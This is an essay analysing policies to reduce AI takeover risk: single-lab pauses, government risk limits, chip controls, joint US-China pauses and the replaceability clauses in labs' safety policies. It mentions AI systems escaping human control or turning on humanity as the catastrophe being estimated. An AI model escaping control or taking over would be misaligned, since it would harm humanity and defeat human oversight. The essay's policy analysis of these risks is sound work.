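In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest publicly available models. The AI Futures Project also assumes three frontier companies in its example, and puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if they all go at full speed. If the companies' risks are equal and independent, each has a 37% chance of causing a takeover. If one closed and the others carried on as before, total risk would fall by 15 points, to about 60%.

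But the risks are unlikely to be independent, because the companies use similar methods. If it is very hard to make powerful AI pursue the goals its developers intend, all three may fail. In the extreme case, the chance of a takeover is 75% however many companies there are, and closing one changes nothing. So with a total risk of 75%, closing one company could lower the risk by anywhere from 0 to 15 points, even before the other two respond.

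The effect of a pause depends on how long competitors take to catch up. According to the AI Futures Project, the United States leads China by about four to eight months, but China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. China would slow down because much of its progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that American companies discovered.

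Gan derives a formula for this. Let G be the gap in capability when the leader stops, a the follower's monthly progress from its own research, and d the fraction of the gap that it closes each month by copying. If a and d stay constant, the follower catches up after

(1/d) × ln(1 + dG/a) months

Copying slows as less remains to copy, so catching up takes longer than the original lead. If a six-month lead takes 12 months to close, copying must account for about 80% of the follower's progress at the start. A follower that did all its own research would catch up in about six months.

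A pause by one American lab gains much less time than a pause by all of them. Chinese companies can still copy the other American labs, which may be close behind the one that paused. To reduce the risk much, a lab's pause probably has to change what other developers do.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two competing firms that would both lose all their future profits in a disaster. In one possible outcome, the follower always races, while the leader races until it is a certain distance beyond what current safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. A firm can benefit from pausing even without an agreement, because its rival also has a reason to avoid disaster. Under other conditions, however, the only stable outcome is that both race forever.

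A lab considering a pause therefore needs to estimate how its rivals will respond. Suppose the pause would lower total risk by 2 points if they joined in, but raise it by 0.1 points if they didn't, because a less careful company would take the lead. The pause then lowers the risk on average if the rivals have more than about a 5% chance of joining. With a 10% chance, it lowers the risk by an average of 0.11 points, which would prevent nearly nine million expected deaths if a catastrophe would kill everyone. With a 2% chance, it raises the risk on average.

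Safety research depends less on what rivals decide. In Gan's model, the leader can raise the share of computing power it uses for safety research from 5% to 25% without slowing down, by taking that power from customers. This cuts total risk by 23 percentage points if the danger ends when one country finishes. If the follower carries on, the improvement almost disappears, unless the follower also learns from the leader's research.

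Publishing the research could therefore make a large difference. If the follower carries on after the leader pauses for 12 months, the chance of catastrophe is 94%, but it falls to 47% if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress. In a full-speed race, the same sharing lowers the chance only from 99% to 94%, because the leader has less time to make safety progress. These figures are for whole countries, and one lab would contribute only part of the knowledge. They also assume that a method developed for one company's systems works on another's and that rivals use it. But a useful published method can reduce the risk even if the lab that developed it falls behind.

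### What a government can change

A government can slow all the labs in its territory at once. The AI Futures Project proposes four ways for the United States to do this:

1. Companies stop improving their best models for a while and use all their computing power to serve customers.
2. Companies use at least, say, 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, most of which they publish.
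3. Companies can use AI for their own research only if the models are at least, say, nine months old.
4. Outside assessors with the same access as employees estimate each company's risk, and the government sets a limit.

It considers the fourth option the best if the government can carry it out well. In its example, this lowers the chance of a takeover from 75% to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The limit on each company's risk would average roughly 1% a month. Three companies that each ran a 1% monthly risk for 18 months would have a combined 42% chance of causing a takeover, which is close to the 40% estimate. The estimates are the group's own judgement, and it says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of progress and how hard the safety problem is.

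The size of the shift depends heavily on the starting risk. In a less dangerous scenario in Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the same regime lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 10%, assuming it removes the same proportion of the underlying danger.

Many people would start from an even lower figure. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The last two rows below apply Gan's proportional cut to these two forecasts. The final column assumes that a catastrophe would kill eight billion people.

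| Starting risk | Whose figure | Risk under the regime | Shift in points | Expected deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | AI Futures Project | 40% | 35 | 2.8 billion |
| 25% | Gan's lower case | 10% | 15 | 1.2 billion |
| 20% | Concerned group | 8% | 12 | 1 billion |
| 0.12% | Sceptical group | 0.04% | 0.08 | 6 million |

Even on the sceptics' figure, the regime would prevent a large number of expected deaths if it removed nearly two-thirds of the danger. But someone who thinks AI carries almost no existential risk may well also doubt that the regime would reduce the danger that much.

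The direction of the effect is also disputed. The AI Futures Project prefers a limit on monthly risk, but in Gan's model that policy is the worst in the table when the follower races. The disagreement is about when to slow down. The AI Futures Project wants most of the delay to come late, when the danger is greatest and AI systems are good enough to help with safety research. It thinks fixed shares of computing power waste much of the delay on earlier, safer stages. In Gan's model, a late delay lets the follower catch up at the most dangerous stage, so spreading the delay out is safer.

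Neither side has shown that the other is wrong. Gan's follower keeps to a fixed path, so it can't slow down as well. The AI Futures Project thinks China might copy American regulation, and would relax the limit if China sped up, so its policy is more flexible than the one Gan tests. But the project's 40% estimate depends on the government noticing the follower's progress in time and being willing to change course.

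#### The White House Accord

So far, the United States has adopted something much weaker. In September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The agreement originally had no deadlines. The companies now have until 31 December to form internal teams and hire outside auditors to monitor the safety of their models, but they face no penalty for being late (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

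None of these commitments limits how much risk a company may take. An auditor might find a serious problem and persuade the company to fix it, but the Accord's largest effect could be to make binding rules easier to introduce later. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration is considering such rules. The risk limits that the AI Futures Project proposes would need experienced outside assessors.

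Suppose the Accord makes a binding regime 2 percentage points more likely. On the AI Futures Project's figures, this lowers total risk by 0.7 percentage points and averts 56 million expected deaths, compared with only about 120,000 on the sceptics' figures. The Accord could instead increase risk if politicians treat voluntary audits as a substitute for binding rules. The AI Futures Project has a similar worry about the policy it favours most, since badly run risk assessments could crowd out rules that are harder to cheat.

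#### Chip controls

The United States also tries to slow its rivals by restricting their access to advanced chips. Chinese companies could get around limits on buying chips by using data centres in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China have needed a licence for the most advanced American chips, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The rule also requires licences for exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

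The Bureau of Industry and Security says its rule aims to protect national security by stopping companies from evading existing controls (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Whether the rule also reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe depends on how the United States uses any extra lead.

In Gan's model, slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens the time it needs to catch up from 12 months to 13.5. This lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 29% to 28% if the leader still pauses for 12 months, and to 24% if the leader uses the extra time to pause for longer. Halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader lowers the chance to 18% with the longest possible pause. In this model, better protection against theft and copying could reduce the risk more than a chip rule.

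The chip rule would also have to be very effective to slow the follower by a quarter. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a 25% cut in speed requires about 44% less computing power. Gan doesn't estimate how much any actual rule would remove, and the United States isn't currently planning a 12-month pause. The 5-point shift is therefore an estimate of what chip controls could add to a pause, and we can infer little from it about their effect on a race.

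### What a coalition can change

When both countries pause, neither has to worry that the other is catching up. This adds surprisingly little to a short pause. In Gan's model, the chance of a catastrophe is 29% if the leader pauses alone for 12 months and 27% if both countries do. But the leader can't pause alone for more than 12 months without losing its lead. Together, the countries can pause for longer:

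| Length of joint pause | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 27% |
| 24 months | 7% |
| 36 months | 2.3% |
| 48 months | 1.5% |

These figures apply when neither country cheats, both continue their safety research, and the first country to finish ends the danger from both. If the follower carries on after the leader finishes, a 24-month pause leaves a 79% chance of a catastrophe. So a joint pause can still fail if it ends with one country much less prepared than the other.

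#### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that cheats after two years can advance faster than one that cheats on the first day. In Gan's model, a trailing country that breaks the agreement at the start needs 12 months to catch up. If it breaks the agreement after two years, it needs only 5.74 months, although the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

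This makes cheating harder to deter. In Gan's example, each country values mutual restraint at 2.5, an open race at 1, and secretly advancing without a response at 3.2. If inspectors discover the secret programme in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get the value of an open race. Let q be the chance that inspectors discover it in time. Cheating doesn't pay if

2.5 ≥ q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3.2

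which requires q to be at least 32%. When inspectors have 12 months, they can reach 32% with monitoring that costs each country 0.86. When they have only 5.74 months, they must work about twice as intensively and the cost rises to 1.80. But each country gains only 1.5 from restraint compared with racing, so neither will pay that much. The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, when the time available falls below 6.89 months.

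Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it would make the agreement impossible from the start. The countries could also promise to do equal amounts of safety research and let inspectors check. This would make restraint more valuable, so the agreement would last 25.5 months if the checks added no cost.

These dates depend on Gan's illustrative values and assume risk-neutral governments. The example also assumes much lower risks than the race model. With the race model's risks, the leader would at first rather tolerate cheating than restart such a dangerous race, so its threat to respond isn't credible, and an agreement works only between about month 6 and month 10. If racing at full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the threat is credible, but the countries gain so little from restraint that they will pay for enough monitoring only at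 the very beginning.

Chip controls could make a joint pause easier or harder to keep, depending on which of two effects is larger. Keeping the follower short of chips gives inspectors more time. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. But a wider lead also reduces what the follower gains from restraint. If the leader expects to win 55% of the control in an open race and the follower 45%, instead of 50% each, the agreement lasts only 10.8 months.

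#### When self-interest is enough

Countries might agree to a moratorium out of self-interest if racing is dangerous and losing is tolerable. In the two-player model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a country that wins by racing avoids catastrophe 85% of the time, while a winner that accepted a moratorium always does. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − W, and catastrophe is worth 0.

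Suppose two evenly matched countries are both observing the moratorium, so that each expects 1 − W/2. If one of them races instead and wins with probability p, it expects

0.85p + (1 − p)(1 − W)

When losing is worth nothing, racing is better if it raises the chance of winning from 50% to more than 59%. When losing is worth half as much as winning, racing must raise that chance above 71%. When losing is worth at least 70% as much, racing is never better, even if it guarantees victory. A coalition can therefore make a moratorium more stable by promising the losing side a good share of the benefits, as well as by threatening those who cheat.

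#### A deal between the United States and China

The most detailed proposal for a coalition is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay the creation of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the plan goes ahead. Under current conditions, he thought it more likely than not that AI systems would turn on humanity. He and his co-authors gave the plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

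If we treat "more likely than not" as at least a 50% chance of a comparable catastrophe, the deal lowers the risk by at least 35 percentage points, to 15%. Making the deal 1 percentage point more likely would then lower the risk by at least 0.35 points, or at least 28 million fewer expected deaths if the catastrophe would kill everyone. But both the 15% and the "more likely than not" are Kokotajlo's personal judgement. According to Semafor, critics who favour faster AI development reject the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity.

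Governments can prepare for a deal without committing to one. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to develop the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends using the existing talks between the United States and China to draft guidelines for managing the risks and prepare ways to check that both sides comply. These steps would do little or nothing to reduce the risk directly, but they could make a deal more likely and cheaper to monitor.

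### How far the estimates agree

The estimates are easiest to compare as reductions in the risk of catastrophe, so a negative figure means that the policy makes a catastrophe more likely. Where there are two figures, the first applies if the first country to finish ends the danger, and the second applies if it doesn't.

| Action | Shift in percentage points | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One of three labs closes and the others don't respond | 0 to 15 | Arithmetic from a judged total of 75% |
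| United States limits monthly risk | 35 | Judgement of the AI Futures Project |
| Leader limits monthly risk while its rival races | −17 or about 0 | Gan's model |
| Leader pauses alone for 12 months and does safety research | 51 or 5 | Gan's model |
| Leader slows its rival by a quarter and pauses for longer | About 5 | Gan's model |
| Both countries pause for 24 months | 73 or 20 | Gan's model |
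| United States and China carry out *AI 2040* | 35 or more | Kokotajlo's judgement |

Most of these figures are between a few and several tens of percentage points, but this agreement is weak evidence because Gan took the 75% risk, the follower's lag and its catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads. The table therefore mostly shows what follows from one group's opinion about the danger. If the risk starts at the sceptics' 0.12%, no policy could lower it by more than 0.12 points.

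There is wider agreement that faster AI progress raises the risk. Both optimistic and pessimistic forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* thought so, because it gives policymakers and society less time to adapt. If AI advances rapidly, the experts expected it to account for about two-thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe this century, meaning one that kills more than 10% of the world's population. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a catastrophe of that size. However, these forecasts concern the overall speed of AI progress, which may not fall if only one actor slows down.

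Forecasts that are conditional on a policy can mislead because the worlds that adopt the policy may differ in other ways that affect the risk. Suppose that in half of all possible worlds, AI is very hard to control and the chance of catastrophe is 60%, while in the other half the chance is only 2%. Governments sign a treaty only in the dangerous worlds, after some frightening accidents, and it cuts the risk there to 30%. A forecaster would correctly report a 30% risk with a treaty and a 2% risk without one, so the treaty would look harmful even though it halved the risk wherever governments signed it. The bias can also make a policy look more effective than it is. A world in which the United States and China manage to carry out a ten-year plan probably has unusually competent governments, which might have kept the risk down without the plan.

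*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on the website AI as Normal Technology, rejects the use of such forecasts altogether. Its argument has some force here, since the same regime averts 160 times as many expected deaths on the concerned group's figures as on the sceptics'. But a government that ignores the forecasts still has to decide whether to slow AI down, and choosing not to is also a bet about the risk.

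Experience won't settle the matter in time, because nobody has observed an AI takeover and a society can't run the same decade twice with different policies. Suppose someone gives equal credence to the 20% and 0.12% forecasts. If humanity reaches 2100 without a catastrophe, they should still give the 20% forecast a credence of about 44%, because a world with a 20% risk usually survives. Shifts in the risk are even harder to detect. To distinguish a policy with a 10% risk from one with a 9.9% risk by counting catastrophes, we would have to watch about 700,000 civilizations under each policy.

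We can learn more about some of the steps between an action and its effect on the risk. Governments can measure how much computing power a chip rule takes away from Chinese companies, how quickly rivals catch up when one lab delays a model, and how often auditors find problems that the companies missed. We could use this evidence to correct the models' assumptions about the race. We would learn much less from it about how likely the winner's AI is to cause a catastrophe, which is what the concerned and sceptical forecasters disagree about most.

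## "If we do not, someone else will"

The head of a leading AI company can hardly claim that a catastrophe would be small compared with everything else of value. But they can claim that their own restraint would barely change the chance of one, because rivals would build the same thing anyway. This is the replaceability argument, and it amounts to saying that the company's probability shift is close to zero. It needs four premises:

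1. Rivals are able to build what the company would have built, at about the same time.
2. Rivals are willing to build it even if the company doesn't.
3. Their version would be no safer.
4. The company's restraint wouldn't influence them.

### What the companies' policies say

Most leading AI companies publish safety policies that describe the safeguards a model needs before they train or release it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with such policies considered how much risk their models add to the risk competitors' models already pose.

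Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened this exception. If another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

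OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. To do so, it must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. In 2026 OpenAI said this framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

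Google DeepMind (2025) called security a "collective-action problem", because one company's precautions achieve much less if others don't take them too. Its Frontier Safety Framework said at the time that whether the company adopted the measures might depend on what other companies did. Google DeepMind removed that sentence seven months later, but Williams and colleagues point out that the company may still accept weaker security for a model that is no more capable than poorly secured public ones.

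Meta's policy takes the idea furthest. A model reaches Meta's "critical" threshold only if some catastrophic scenario would not happen without that model. Read literally, this means that two equally dangerous models can both stay below the threshold, because either could enable the catastrophe without the other.

### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Anthropic used to promise that it would stop training more capable models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. In February 2026, version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this promise with a list of measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do, and a list of more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" on its own.

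Anthropic's main reason was that if one developer paused, the world could become less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation hadn't yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. Tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The federal government had made little progress on AI safety. A company acting alone might also be unable to provide some of the safeguards that later models would need. A RAND report called the highest standard of security against theft "currently not possible" and said it would probably require help from national security agencies. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral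 commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The new policy limits how Anthropic can use the replaceability argument. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and an external body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must both approve. Anthropic also promises to delay development if it is clearly in the lead and can't make a strong case for safety, or if all its relevant competitors can make such a case and it hasn't matched them. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances. But it doesn't firmly promise to pause when several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards, which is when the replaceability argument is most tempting.

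The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, criticized the change. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further.

Anthropic itself has warned about the speed of AI development. In 2026 it reported that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, and argued that the world should keep open the option of slowing or pausing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes Anthropic as saying that an effective slowdown "would likely be a good thing". But it is consistent to think both that a race is dangerous and that dropping out unilaterally wouldn't help.

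### How well the premises hold up

Rivals are clearly able to build powerful AI, partly because the leaders help them. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic accepts that other developers can train on its models' outputs, infer its methods and attract more investment once Anthropic has shown that AI is profitable. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, adds that companies push harder when they are behind, and thinks that Anthropic's lead has had a large effect on OpenAI. If the leader stopped, its rivals might still build powerful AI, but later. The replaceability argument often leaves out this delay and the safety research that could happen during it.

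The evidence that rivals are willing to go ahead is stronger. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. But they don't always go ahead at full speed. That August, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. Meanwhile, Anthropic was making heavy use of an unreleased system, Model 2, for its own work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). One person quoted there thought that Anthropic would probably be the first to reach artificial general intelligence if everyone else slowed down and it didn't pause internally. OpenAI could therefore see Anthropic as the rival that would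 go ahead anyway.

Companies differ a lot in how safe they are. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Mistral replied that the index penalizes companies that publish their models for others to adapt, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). If a less careful company would take over the leader's customers and staff, the leader could even raise the risk by stopping. This strengthens the case for continuing, but a company that argues this way is no longer claiming that its effect is negligible. It is also poorly placed to judge whether it is the more careful one. Williams and colleagues note that companies rarely know all of a competitor's safeguards, have trouble evaluating their own, and have an obvious incentive to think that their own are better.

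The premise about influence is the weakest, and the companies' documents contradict it. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its first one. The clauses on rivals also create influence that might not otherwise exist. If OpenAI may relax its safeguards when a competitor has weaker ones, that competitor's restraint affects what OpenAI does. Companies can also copy bad practices. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026, although they may have been responding to the same political pressure rather than to each other.

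Even if all four premises were true, they would support the claim that stopping is pointless better than they would support weakening safeguards, which is what most of the clauses allow. Suppose a terrorist could get help with a biological weapon from a rival's unguarded model. Williams and colleagues point out that the terrorist may not know this, may find that model hard to use, or may do more damage by combining it with a second one. Some risks also add up. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%.

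### Three identical labs

Suppose three identical labs are each deciding whether to build a powerful AI system using the same method. There is a 30% chance that the method has a flaw that would make any system built with it cause a catastrophe. Each system also has a separate 0.1% chance of accidentally causing a catastrophe.

| Number of labs that build | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 3 | 30.21% |
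| 2 | 30.14% |
| 1 | 30.07% |
| 0 | 0% |

Each lab expects the other two to go ahead, so each can truthfully report that stopping would lower the risk by only 0.07 percentage points. The three reports add up to 0.21 points, less than 1% of the total risk. The other 30 points appear in none of the reports, even though the three labs together create all of the risk.

Each lab has done the arithmetic correctly, but has measured its effect assuming that the other two carry on. If the labs stopped one after another, the first two would each lower the risk by 0.07 points and the last would lower it by 30.07, although all three would have taken the same action.

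If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, even a shift of 0.07 percentage points in its probability amounts to 5.6 million expected deaths. That shift moves probability between survival and extinction, so a lab can't use the smallness argument to ignore caution, even if it is right about how little it changes the risk.

### Parfit on harms that people cause together

Derek Parfit discussed cases like this in a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) on five "mistakes in moral mathematics". Correcting one of these mistakes supports the labs' argument. A hundred miners are trapped, and four people can save them by standing on a platform that raises a lift. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself, in which case a fifth person would take your place on the platform. If we credited each rescuer with saving 25 miners, you would do more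 good by staying. Parfit thinks you should save the ten, because the miners will survive either way. By the same reasoning, we can't assign each lab a third of the 30% risk and conclude that it would lower the risk by ten percentage points by stopping alone.

Another of the mistakes, considering only the effects of single acts, counts against the labs. Suppose two people shoot a victim at the same moment, and either bullet would have been fatal. Neither shot makes a difference by itself, so on this view neither person did anything wrong. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. The group that does the harm is the smallest one whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. In the example of the labs, that group is all three.

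Parfit also warns against ignoring effects because they are too small to notice. In his example, a thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the effect of a single press, but together the presses cause agony. Williams and colleagues describe a similar danger for AI. Several companies could each accept an increase in risk that seems too small to matter, and the total could become substantial without anyone noticing.

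Some courts already reason this way. In another example from Williams and colleagues, a worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can say that protecting the worker would have made no difference, but some jurisdictions would hold all five operators liable. Parfit's test is less clear here because preventing the cancer would have taken precautions at any four of the mines, so there is no single smallest group.

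A lab could defend itself with another of Parfit's cases. Someone has given a victim a poison that will soon cause a painful death. A second person can save somebody else's life, but only in a way that also kills the victim immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks the second person does nothing wrong. A lab might say its rivals have already created the danger, and that it builds AI only to do some good that nobody else would. For this defence to work, the lab must be prepared to stop if its rivals do, and it can't be one of the reasons they are going ahead. If all three labs say they are only responding to the other two, none of them can use this defence, because no lab is in the position of the poisoner.

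Someone who cares only about total value can accept that the three labs together cause the danger and still ask what one lab should do if the others won't stop. Parfit's principle implies that building can be wrong even when a lab that stopped on its own would save almost nobody, which goes beyond judging a single choice by its effects. But even a lab that rejects the principle has strong reason to look for a way to get all three to stop.

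### Should similar labs treat their choices as linked?

Labs that face the same evidence and reason in the same way may well reach the same decision. Under evidential decision theory, each lab should therefore treat its own choice as evidence about the others' choices. Suppose a lab sees no chance that both other labs will stop, but deciding to stop itself would raise that estimate to 1%. Stopping then lowers its estimate of the risk by 0.37 percentage points instead of 0.07. If the estimated chance that both others will stop rises to 10%, the reduction is about 3 points.

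Real labs are less alike than this. They work under different governments, and one lab's pause could encourage the others to continue by making it easier for them to win. Even with two very similar companies, it is hard to say how much one's decision reveals about the other's, because each already knows a lot about how the other behaves. The evidential argument is therefore a weak reason for one company to pause alone.

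A lab can link its decision to the others' without relying on evidential decision theory by promising to stop if the other two do, with inspections to check. It loses little by making the promise if they refuse. If all three make the promise and keep it, the risk falls from 30.21% to zero, and no lab has to stop alone. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors when they all have strong safety measures is a limited version of this. OpenAI's clause works in the other direction, since it allows weaker safeguards when a rival's are weak. OpenAI must still remain more protective than the rival, but how weak its safeguards can become depends on the least careful company.

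### Stopping and steering

Companies that call themselves replaceable also tend to say the world is better off because they exist. Anthropic's February risk report says the company would lose a "hard-to-replicate opportunity" to benefit the public if it left the frontier. It may seem inconsistent for a company to claim that others would do the same harm in its absence but not the same good.

The two claims can both be true if they concern different choices. One is about stopping, after which rivals would build similar systems anyway. The other is about steering, or staying in the race and changing how everyone runs it. Anthropic says it develops safety techniques, makes them cheap enough for competitors to adopt, and informs governments about dangers that other companies might play down. In the three-lab example, suppose one lab's published research would lower the chance of a flaw in the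 shared method from 30% to 27%. If the lab stays and does the research, the risk is about 27.2%. If it stops first, the risk is 30.1%, because rivals would replace its systems but not its research.

If rivals would build the same systems anyway, they would also provide most of the same medical advances and economic growth, so a company that uses this reply to dismiss the dangers can't take credit for those benefits. Anthropic's report is largely consistent on this point, because it counts only the benefits beyond those of the industry as a whole. The report also doesn't use this reply to excuse a high risk, since Anthropic judged the risks from its own models at the time to be low.

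Steering also works only if rivals respond to what the company does, which the replaceability argument denies. Anthropic could answer that competitors will copy a safety technique that is easy to adopt, but not a pause that would set them back. That is plausible, and it fits the history of Anthropic's first safety policy, which others imitated when a pause was still a distant possibility. But if imitation depends on how much rivals must give up, Anthropic should also consider restraint that demands less, such as a short delay or a pause that depends on others joining.

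The benefits of steering must also outweigh the harm from speeding up the race. In the example, the lab would cancel the whole benefit of the research if its presence left everyone less time for safety work and raised the chance of a flaw by three points. Anthropic says in its report that this acceleration is difficult to analyse and could either increase or reduce the overall risk. By August, Anthropic had concluded that its continued development passed a cost-benefit test, but thezvi doubts that the company can judge this objectively.

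In thezvi's view, much depends on how Anthropic acts later, since it wanted to reach the frontier so that it could influence what happens there. The most valuable use of that influence might be to stop, or to persuade others to stop, when stopping requires a large sacrifice. Anthropic's public promise to pause was some evidence that it would do so. Without that promise, outsiders have to rely more on their trust in the people who run the company.
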